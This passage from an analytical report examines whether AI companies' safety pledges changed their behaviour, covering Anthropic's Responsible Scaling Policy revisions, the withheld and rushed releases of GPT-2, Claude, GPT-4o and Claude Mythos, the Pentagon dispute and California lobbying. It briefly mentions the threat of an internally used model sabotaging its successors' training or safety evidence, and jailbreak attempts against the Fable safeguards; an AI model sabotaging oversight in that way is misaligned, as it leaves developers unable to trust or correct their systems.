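Some of the early changes followed the company's own lapses. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had not designed the tests in one field around the sixfold margin (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing such small failures, and a rushed test may well be worse than a late one, but it responded to both breaches by relaxing the rules. Version 2.0 doubled the interval between tests and dropped the fixed margin.

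Anthropic also weakened its 2023 promise on finances. By version 2.2, it promised only to "set expectations with internal stakeholders" about possible pauses. The minimum payments in its computing contracts have since made a long pause much harder to afford.

When Opus 4 came out, the journalist Garrison Lovely noticed that Anthropic had dropped another commitment. In 2023 the company had promised to define ASL-4, including tests for early warning signs, before it trained an ASL-3 model. In *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (Lovely, 2025), he reports that Anthropic had since published broad capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed tests. A company spokesperson told him that the 2023 policy was "outdated". The word "quietly" is only partly fair. Anthropic had recorded the change in the policy's changelog in March 2025, but its main page of past versions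 did not mention it.

### What replaced the pause

Anthropic (2026) said that version 3 restructured its policy, separating what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. The right-hand column below quotes version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026).

| | Earlier versions | Version 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| If safeguards are missing | "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" (2025) | "we would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" |
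| Acceptable risk | "keep risks below acceptable levels" (2025) | Anthropic explains whether risks are "justified by their corresponding benefits to the world" |
| Safeguards for future models | "commit to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3" (2023) | "not hard commitments but rather public goals" |
| Other developers | Their risky models do not make it "acceptable for ours" (2023) | "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole" |

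Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections and promised to maintain them whatever its rivals do. It now promises to delay development in only two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress.

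In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

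Suppose three labs are about to build highly capable models. Anthropic and one other lab are careful, but the third is reckless and has weak safeguards. Anthropic also has no lead, so neither promise in the revised policy applies. The 2023 policy would have required a pause if Anthropic's own safeguards were not ready. Anthropic writes that such a conflict "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for.

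Anthropic would still have to explain its decision in a Risk Report, which it now publishes every three to six months and which covers its public models and some that it uses only internally. If its case for going ahead depends heavily on the danger from other companies' models, the board and the trustees must both approve the report, a power the trustees did not have before. Outside review is required only when a model is highly capable and Anthropic has removed important information from the public report, though the trustees can also request one.

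### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic concedes that its thresholds are much vaguer than it expected. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer show that the risk is low. But these tests don't show that the risk is high either, and by the time a long laboratory study has finished, more powerful models are available. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act. That mostly did not happen, given the ambiguous evidence and an American political climate that favoured competitiveness over regulation.

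The higher levels were also beyond what one company could do. The research institute RAND describes its top security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. It also argues that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research.

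Williams and Freund, who wrote *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* for the policy institute GovAI, add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the admission could be so expensive. They at first disliked the rewrite but came to see it more favourably. They had never thought a pause likely, and they prefer a company that is open about its limits to one that leaves in place a promise it won't carry out. They still think Anthropic could have committed to more, such as minimum staff or money for its safety goals. They also worry that other companies will copy the retreat without the new reports.

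### How Anthropic and OpenAI treat a careless rival

Anthropic had abandoned its 2023 position on competitors long before version 3. According to Williams and Freund, version 2 had a broad escape clause in a footnote. If another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own contribution to the danger would be small. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate. So the pledge to pause was conditional from October 2024. Williams and Freund say that many people thought the pledge was binding, and that Anthropic did not correct them.

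OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework for frontier safety. The clause allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed and judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce that it is relaxing them and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

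OpenAI's clause was stricter than Anthropic's. Anthropic could act when a rival was "on track" to pass a threshold, and it set no minimum for its own safeguards. But OpenAI's minimum depended on the rival's safeguards. If OpenAI's filters stopped 95% of attempts at misuse and the rival's stopped 40%, OpenAI could let its own fall to 50% and still be more protective. It could also argue that the overall risk had hardly changed, since attackers would otherwise use the rival's model. Each company would decide for itself whether the conditions were met.

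Version 3 went further than either clause. Both clauses let a company weaken its strong safeguards only in response to a rival's bad behaviour. Anthropic now keeps its existing protections by default and promises stronger ones for highly capable models only if it has a clear lead or its rivals are careful too.

### The frontier compliance framework

California, New York and the European Union have started to require frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from the voluntary RSP, to help meet these requirements. The separation matters because California's law, SB 53, requires large developers to follow the framework they publish and lets the state seek fines of up to $1 million per violation.

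In October 2026 Nathan Calvin of the AI policy group Encode criticised this arrangement in a list of complaints that Mowshowitz reproduces. He argued that the compliance framework was weaker than the RSP and had "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments", meaning the company's own use of its models. Internal use can be dangerous before any customer has access. Anthropic warns that a model used inside an AI company might sabotage the training of its successors or the evidence about their safety.

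The RSP addresses internal use mostly through reporting. If Anthropic finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of this kind than those it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. If Calvin has read the compliance framework correctly, a state could not easily penalise Anthropic for using a risky model internally, and the voluntary policy would let the company start using the model before explaining the risk to anyone outside.

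### Whether the pledge changed anything

Calvin's list also included version 3 itself, described as a retreat from unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Futurism suggested that Anthropic might be moving away from its founding principles, as OpenAI had. It quoted Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as telling TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

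Anthropic's account of the timing largely agrees with its critics'. It wrote that it wanted to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels". Two weeks earlier, it had said that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models could do the work of a junior AI researcher, which was one of the old thresholds. But crossing that threshold would not have stopped training. It required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing the wrong goals. There is no evidence that Anthropic had a model in February 2026 that the pledge would have blocked. It gave up a promise that it expected to become too burdensome, probably within a few model generations.

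Amodei replied to Calvin at length that October. According to Mowshowitz, he defended version 3 and the compliance framework as necessary for flexibility, and argued that transparency and outside review had proved more useful. The argument has some merit. Mowshowitz notes that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had questioned the methods behind a Risk Report while agreeing that the risk was low. That is a more informative check than a pledge nobody had invoked. But a report can't stop a training run, and Anthropic still decides what most of its reports contain. Williams and Freund expect that a report admitting unacceptable risk would alarm people much less than a pause would.

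A pledge that a company can amend may still constrain it if amending the pledge is embarrassing. A company that reaches a threshold can build the safeguards, wait, or change the rule. Suppose the safeguards cost $50 million, each month of delay costs $200 million, and changing the rule would lose the company trust worth $500 million. The company will build the safeguards. But if the next set of safeguards would take three years to develop, waiting would cost $7.2 billion, so the company will change the rule.

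The numbers are invented, but Anthropic behaved similarly. It says the policy led it to develop its classifiers, and that it could put ASL-3 in place at a reasonable cost. This is the company's own account, but the record supports it. Anthropic accepted extra computing costs and some customer annoyance on the basis of evidence it considered inconclusive, and it kept the protections after dropping the pledge. An ordinary company might have built similar filters because it feared lawsuits, and some of Anthropic's competitors have since done so. Anthropic reported no pause in training during the 29 months the pledge was in force. It did not announce a delay to a large training run until November 2026, nine months after dropping the pledge.

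## Release decisions: models held back and a model released in haste

Anthropic reported no pause in training while its pledge was in force, but it has twice kept a finished model from the public, in 2022 and 2026. OpenAI had done the same with GPT-2 in 2019, but it released GPT-4o in haste in 2024. Release decisions are easier to assess than pledges because releases have dates, products have prices, and a competitor is usually selling something similar.

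### GPT-2 in 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on about eight million web pages that could continue a prompt with several fairly coherent paragraphs. OpenAI published a paper and a small version of the model but kept back the full one, fearing that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam and abuse. OpenAI planned to release larger versions a few months apart and watch for misuse in between, which it called a staged release.

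OpenAI released two intermediate versions of GPT-2 in May and August 2019 and the full model on 5 November. By then, two graduate students at Brown University had built a copy with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing and put it online. OpenAI said that month that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Its partners at Cornell University had found that readers rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than text from the August version.

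OpenAI lost almost nothing commercially by delaying GPT-2, because it had no products and never planned to charge for the model. The delay annoyed academics, who could not check the results and accused the company of seeking attention. Headlines around the world described an AI too dangerous to release. Less than a month later, OpenAI announced the capped-profit company through which it hoped to raise billions. There is no evidence that fundraising motivated the delay, and OpenAI had written in its Charter a year earlier that it expected safety concerns to reduce what it published.

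Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's research director, co-wrote the GPT-2 paper, and Jack Clark, its policy director, publicly defended the delay. Both later co-founded Anthropic.

### The first Claude in 2022

Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* that it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. TIME reported in a 2024 profile that training ended that summer, and that Anthropic delayed the release because it wanted to do more safety testing and did not want to start a dangerous race. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Anthropic released Claude on 14 March 2023, the same day that OpenAI launched GPT-4.

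Anthropic did not announce in 2022 that it was holding anything back, so publicity can't explain this delay, and the stated reasons come from later accounts. *Core views*, which Anthropic published a few days before the launch, says that the company was now deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. The delay fits with a wish not to push the public frontier forward, but it also fits with a company that was about a year old and had neither the engineers nor the computing power to serve millions of people.

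In hindsight the delay may have been extremely expensive. UBS analysts estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, and Anthropic has never caught up among consumers. But Anthropic's leaders probably expected to lose much less, and their expectations are better evidence of their motives than the outcome is. Even OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a "research preview", and its success surprised the people who had built it. Amodei has since said that consumer apps reward addictive design and that selling to businesses suits Anthropic's values better. He may always have believed this, but the belief also makes it easier to accept having missed the consumer market.

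Anthropic had kept Claude private to avoid a race, but the delay did not prevent one. The *Atlantic* reported in November 2023 that OpenAI's leaders hurried to release ChatGPT partly because they had heard that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. If that is right, Anthropic helped to start the race by building Claude.

### GPT-4o in 2024

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, which could handle text, images and speech, on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The launch was an early trial of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had adopted five months before. That July the *Washington Post* reported that the team responsible for the framework's tests had about a week to run them. Employees told the paper that OpenAI had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe, and one said that "we basically failed at the process".

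A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the testing team told the *Post* anonymously that the tests had met the framework's requirements, but that this was not the best way to do them. OpenAI wrote that August that more than 100 outside testers had access to versions of the model from early March until late June. This supports its claim that the safety work took longer than a week, but also means that some of the work happened after the public had the model.

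The *Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2024 that executives had wanted to launch GPT-4o before Google's conference and that safety staff had worked twenty-hour days. It also reported that a later analysis had found the model too persuasive by OpenAI's own standards. But in its published results, OpenAI rated GPT-4o narrowly "medium" for persuasion, and its framework allowed the release of medium-risk models. If the published rating is right, slower testing would have led to the same decision, but nobody at OpenAI could have been sure of that at the launch in May.

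The most charitable explanation is inexperience, since a team running a new procedure may not know how long it takes. But OpenAI could have postponed the release. It would have lost a headline but little immediate revenue, because it was giving the model to free users. In June it did delay the new voice mode by a month, partly to improve how the model detected and refused certain content, but by then its demonstration of the voice mode had already upstaged Google.

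Families who have sued OpenAI over the suicides of ChatGPT users have cited the shortened tests. OpenAI denies responsibility for the deaths. The tests looked for catastrophic risks such as help with weapons and hacking, so running them longer probably would not have revealed the harm the families allege.

### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of a more powerful model on 24 February 2026, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of the model's system card (the long technical report that accompanies a new model). Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the pledge to pause, took effect the same day. Older versions of the policy had no formal threshold for hacking, the ability that most worried Anthropic about this model, so the timing may look worse than it is.

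| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff start using an early version |
| 7 April | Anthropic offers Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations |
| 2 June | It invites about 150 more |
| 9 June | It releases Claude Fable 5 to everyone, and Claude Mythos 5 to its partners |
| 12 June | The US government orders it to restrict both models, and it withdraws them |
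| 26 June | The government lets selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

In April Anthropic wrote in Mythos Preview's system card that it had decided not to make the model generally available because of a large increase in capabilities. The model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about. Anthropic instead offered it to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix their flaws before attackers had similar tools. The programme's page, *Project Glasswing*, names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. The company also promised up to $100 million in free use of its models and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

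Anthropic's scaling policy did not require it to withhold the model. A LessWrong discussion, *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, quotes the company as writing that the decision did not stem from the policy. This could be seen as a failure of the policy, which did not cover the most worrying release Anthropic had faced. It also means that Anthropic's leaders withheld a very valuable product when none of their own rules required them to.

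Amodei claims that Anthropic gave up much of a several-month lead by withholding the model. He also said that this had hurt the company commercially, in an interview with Emily Chang of Bloomberg, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). Every company needs some time between first using a model internally and selling it, so the delay is probably best measured as the nine weeks from 7 April to 9 June. That would be about half of a four-month lead, or a little under a third of a seven-month one.

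Anthropic gave up nine weeks of general sales, but it kept more of its lead than this suggests because its staff could use the model for research throughout. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic still reported the best results of any model on nearly all the benchmarks it had tried.

### How dangerous Mythos was

Sceptics suspected that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. The research group Epoch AI collected the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which separates two skills that an attacker needs. The first is finding a flaw in software. The second is developing an exploit, a way of using a known flaw to crash the program or take control of it.

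Epoch AI combined about fifteen sets of hacking tests, most of which measure exploit development, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some people had thought the two models were roughly equal, partly because they were looking at results from an early version of Mythos. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, also found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

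The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities reported was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also sharply increased spending on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. The maintainers of curl, heavily checked software for transferring data, had already scanned their code with other AI tools. Mythos found one minor vulnerability in it and raised four false alarms.

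Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were not just "hype", and that wide access to them would probably force everyone to fix software much faster. This supports Anthropic's decision. The model was most clearly ahead at turning a known flaw into a working attack, a skill attackers can use in the weeks before everyone installs a fix.

But Anthropic did not fully control who had access. A handful of people in a private online forum got into Mythos on the day of the announcement and used it regularly afterward, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). A company that considers a model too dangerous to sell has a strong reason to guard it, so this was a serious lapse even if the decision not to sell it was sincere.

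### Computing power, publicity and favoured customers

The most plausible commercial explanation for delaying Claude Mythos is that Anthropic could not have met demand. Lee (2026), in *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, reports that this suspicion grew as Anthropic's services became unreliable, and that the company said its only motive was safety. Analytics Insight's *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns* argues that limited computing power may have slowed the company, but that it chose how to release the model based on safety concerns.

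Anthropic was short of computing capacity. Amodei told Chang that the company had planned for its computing power to grow tenfold in a year, but its revenue more than tripled in the first quarter, a pace of about eightyfold a year. In June, Anthropic included Fable 5 in its subscriptions for only two weeks. After that, subscribers had to pay for what they used until there was enough capacity.

That June arrangement is also evidence that limited capacity was not the whole explanation. A company with a popular model and too few chips can raise the price or limit each customer's use, and Anthropic did both at various times. Such a company doesn't need to vet customers' security or give away up to $100 million of the scarce service. Scarcity probably did reduce the sales Anthropic gave up, because it could not have sold unlimited access anyway. If it could have served only a third of the demand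 in April, it gave up only a third of the sales that meeting all the demand would have brought.

Publicity is harder to rule out. *Release tension* (2026), an article from that April, describes exclusivity as a powerful marketing tool and reports that an Asian bank's board demanded to know how the bank could get access too. The newsletter article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares the launch with OpenAI's handling of GPT-2. In both cases the company warned about its own model and received enormous attention. But Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, argues that the fear in 2019 was vague, whereas Mythos could have given anyone with a credit card working attacks on every major operating system. Epoch AI's review supports this distinction, though perhaps a slightly less dramatic version of it.

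Four of the eleven outside launch partners (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia) were also among Anthropic's biggest backers, and they got a head start over competitors who were equally exposed to attack. But they also run or supply much of the world's computing, so a programme without them would have protected far fewer people. Favouritism was less obvious in the second group. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers, and says the first partners had already found over 10,000 serious flaws.

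An ordinary company might also have wanted some form of restriction, to avoid being blamed by hospitals and banks for a wave of attacks. But the victims would mostly not have been its customers. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that markets do much more to discourage accidents that harm a product's buyers than catastrophes that harm other people. A developer will lose customers if its model deletes their files, but may not lose any if its model helps a criminal shut down a hospital. The Mythos decision is therefore better evidence of concern for others than a similar delay over a faulty product would be.

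### From Mythos to Fable 5

In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, dated 2 June, Anthropic wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which it and, as far as it knew, all other developers "have yet to develop". Seven days later it released Fable 5, the same underlying model as Mythos 5, and said that its safeguards were now robust enough. Outside testers had already spent weeks attacking these safeguards, so some version of them must have existed on 2 June. Either the earlier statement was out of date when published, or Anthropic accepted within a week safeguards that it had not yet considered sufficient.

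Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the safeguards. Classifiers flag requests about hacking, most requests about biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into another model. Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers the flagged requests instead, and the user is told. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outsiders spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty programme without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that removes all the safeguards. The AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial.

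Anthropic wrote that it wanted to release Fable safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". The safeguards blocked too much, which mostly inconvenienced its own customers. Biologists with innocent questions got worse answers, for example, and the company received more complaints. OpenAI was also in a hurry in 2024, but it kept to its release date by compressing the tests, which put the public at some additional risk.

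Some of the other safeguards also suited the business. Anthropic began to keep all traffic on these models for 30 days, including traffic from companies whose data it had promised not to keep. It said this would help it detect attacks and that it would not train models on the data. Thompson suspects it eventually will, because records of real use are so valuable for improving a model.

Anthropic also planned to make Fable secretly less useful for developing rival frontier models, saying it did not want to speed up developers with weaker safeguards. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After criticism, it agreed to pass such requests to Opus 4.8 openly. The original plan would have given customers deliberately worse answers without their knowledge, and would have hurt Anthropic's competitors most. Thompson notes that Anthropic's safety arguments regularly turn out to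 be good for its business, though he accepts that the cautious introduction of Mythos was justified.

Anthropic has continued to restrict the version without the full safeguards. According to its page for the latest model in the series, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, access to the previous model, Mythos 5.1, also remained limited to a small set of vetted organisations.

### The withdrawal the government ordered

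Three days after the launch, at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an order under American export controls to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It could not separate these users from the rest at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

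The government was apparently worried about a jailbreak that Amazon researchers had reported. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that the technique was narrow and revealed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The company said it still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards against the technique.

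Anthropic had no lawful way to keep selling the models and objected to the order, so this withdrawal should not count in its favour as a sacrifice. The objection is not good evidence against its values either, since both a company that cared only about revenue and a careful one that thought the government had misread a minor finding would have objected. Officials also put pressure on OpenAI that month, asking it to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

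### When a lab is likely to hold back

| Model | Competition at the time | Wait before general release | What the lab lost, or would have lost, by waiting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | Nobody was selling anything similar | Almost nine months | No revenue |
| First Claude | No popular chatbot until ChatGPT | Seven to twelve months | Perhaps the consumer market, which few people foresaw |
| GPT-4o | Google's conference was the next day | None | A headline |
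| Claude Mythos | GPT-5.5 was close, but weaker at exploits | Nine weeks | Some sales, limited by scarce computing power |

All three delays began when the lab was ahead of its competitors or when the market barely existed. The hurried launch came when a rival was about to make an announcement. OpenAI behaved very differently in 2019 and 2024 under much the same stated mission, which suggests that competition affected its decisions more than the mission did. But the company had also changed in other ways, and several people behind the GPT-2 delay had left.

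A lab's decision also seems to depend on whether it already knows of a specific danger. By April 2026 Anthropic could point to thousands of real vulnerabilities, whereas OpenAI was still testing GPT-4o days before its launch. A lab that shortens its tests to launch sooner is therefore also less likely to find a reason to wait.

It is also easier for a lab to hold back a model that it can still benefit from. Anthropic could use Mythos in its own research and strengthen its relations with about 50 important organisations while withholding the model from the public. Halting both internal use and sales would have meant giving up much more, and none of these labs attempted it.

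Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and they are not a random sample. Outsiders know about the delays mainly because the labs described them, and about the rushed tests because employees talked to reporters. There may be undisclosed examples of both. Still, if a lead makes it easier for a lab to show restraint, labs should show less of it as the gap between the leading labs narrows.

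## Dealings with government: the Pentagon contract and lobbying on AI law

Anthropic gave up about nine weeks of general sales by withholding Mythos. Six weeks before announcing that decision, it had refused a demand from the American military and risked losing much more. Governments both buy AI models and write the rules for developing them, so a lab's dealings with them leave a record of the business it turned down and the laws it asked for.

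### The two uses Anthropic would not permit

Anthropic willingly supplied the military. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the company made special versions for them called Claude Gov. In July 2025 it won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Its terms for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a person making the decision. These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of stopping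 a forbidden use.

Amodei told Pentagon officials that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might cause. Part of his argument about surveillance was that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency that promised to obey the law could still lawfully buy location records from a data broker and use a capable model to combine them with other records to profile millions of people.

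Both limits concern what people might do with Claude, not the risk of Claude escaping human control. The dispute is therefore good evidence of whether Anthropic will accept losses for its principles, but only indirect evidence of how it would handle the catastrophic risks it gives as a reason for existing.

### The demand and the designation

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the defence secretary), gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier whose products might be sabotaged or manipulated. Although the label would treat Anthropic as a danger to national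 security, Hegseth also said he might force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which would treat the company as essential.

Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. Formal designations under two laws followed in early March.

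The Pentagon agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, less than 1% of the $14 billion annual sales rate Anthropic had reported that month. The threat to its other business was much more serious. Anthropic told the courts that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Read literally, Hegseth's ban also covered Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which have Pentagon contracts and supply much of Anthropic's computing power. Amodei knew of this risk when he refused, because Hegseth had threatened at the February meeting to cut Anthropic off from anyone affiliated with his department.

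The refusal also brought Anthropic some benefits, though the company could not have counted on them beforehand. Claude went to the top of Apple's American app chart that weekend, and Anthropic's revenue more than tripled in the first quarter.

### What the rivals did

Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised such concerns. Musk's xAI had already accepted the "all lawful uses" terms. On the night of 27 February, Altman announced that OpenAI would supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. He said the agreement reflected the same two principles, but it let the Pentagon use the models for all lawful purposes and relied largely on existing law and policy as safeguards. After a backlash, Altman admitted that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added explicit wording against domestic surveillance of Americans.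 In April, Google agreed to let its AI be used for any lawful government purpose.

Anthropic's usual argument for competing could have justified signing the contract. If the Pentagon was going to use AI anyway, a careful supplier might do more good by taking the work than by refusing it. OpenAI's decision fits that reasoning better than Anthropic's does. Since three competitors took the work, Anthropic's refusal probably did little to prevent the uses the company objected to, though OpenAI might not have written its extra clause without the controversy.

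According to Clearinghouse, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, acting in a personal capacity. Several technology trade groups also filed in support. But OpenAI's and Google's decisions to take the work are still the best available guide to what an ordinary company would have done.

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts. Judge Rita Lin decided the California case on 27 August. A panel of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., decided the other 2–1 on 25 September (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label*, 2026).

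| | California, August | Washington, September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law the Pentagon used | A military procurement law | A broader supply-chain security law from 2018 |
| Is Anthropic a supply-chain risk? | No, it does not meet the law's definition | Yes, and its good intentions make no difference |
| Can it interfere with Claude? | It has no access once Claude is running in a national security system | It shapes each new version through training |
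| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

Both rulings can stand because the laws differ. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, but the two courts disagree about the government's motive. Lin's view of the motive fits officials' actions better, because after the ban the Pentagon kept negotiating and told Anthropic that "we are very close here". The appeals court's point about training is also fair, because a customer that depends on regular new versions has to trust the company that trains them, regardless of how much access that company has to the old ones.

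Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank close to the administration, argues against Anthropic in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he argues that a supplier the military depends on should not reserve control over lawful uses. Elected officials, unlike Amodei, answer to voters for military decisions. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but a much weaker reason to call the company a security threat. Lin said the Pentagon was free to change suppliers, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it do so. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, warned that any replacement supplier would now face the same choice between agreeing to the Secretary's demands and risking being labelled a security threat.

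On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Asks Full D.C. Circuit to Rehear Challenge*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, contractors cannot use Claude on defence contracts.

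Anthropic has kept both limits since February, at real risk to its business, while its competitors accepted terms that it refused. This is among the hardest of its decisions to explain by commercial interest.

### California's two safety bills

Lobbying tests a company's commitment to safety in a different way. A company that believes AI could kill millions of people should want laws that constrain careless developers, even when those laws also constrain the company itself.

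SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers that spent more than $100 million training a model to write safety plans, hire auditors and be able to shut the model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In September 2025 he signed a milder bill, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and protects whistleblowers.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
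| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047 | Asked for amendments, then gave cautious support | Opposed | Opposed |
| SB 53 | Endorsed | Did not endorse; asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead | Did not endorse; trade groups it belongs to opposed the bill |
| Election spending | $20 million to a group that favours AI regulation | None by the company; its president and his wife gave about $25 million to a group that opposes strict state rules | Mostly conventional lobbying |

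Anthropic made its support for SB 1047 conditional on changes to the bill. In July 2024 it asked legislators to remove most of the state's power to act before a disaster and to rely instead on holding companies liable afterwards. After legislators made some of these changes, Amodei told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was not certain of this.

Amodei gave more detail in a December 2026 post, which the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported in *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026). He wrote that the large companies all hated SB 1047, and that he thought a veto was almost certain unless at least one of them was neutral. He had sketched several alternative designs for the bill, written most of the letter proposing amendments, and telephoned the governor. This is a reasonable account of a political compromise, but the governor still vetoed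 the weakened bill, and the compromise put Anthropic, the company most worried about catastrophe, on record against early intervention.

SB 53 mostly required things that Anthropic already did, such as publishing a safety framework. OpenAI and Google also had frameworks but did not endorse the bill. Calvin, whose group Encode had campaigned for SB 53, said that OpenAI demanded his private messages about the bill through a subpoena in Musk's lawsuit. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding its critics.

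Supporting regulation also hurt Anthropic politically. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company in October 2025 of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In his reply to Calvin a year later, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei lists supporting SB 53 among the decisions that hurt the company and says Anthropic had argued for a stronger version.

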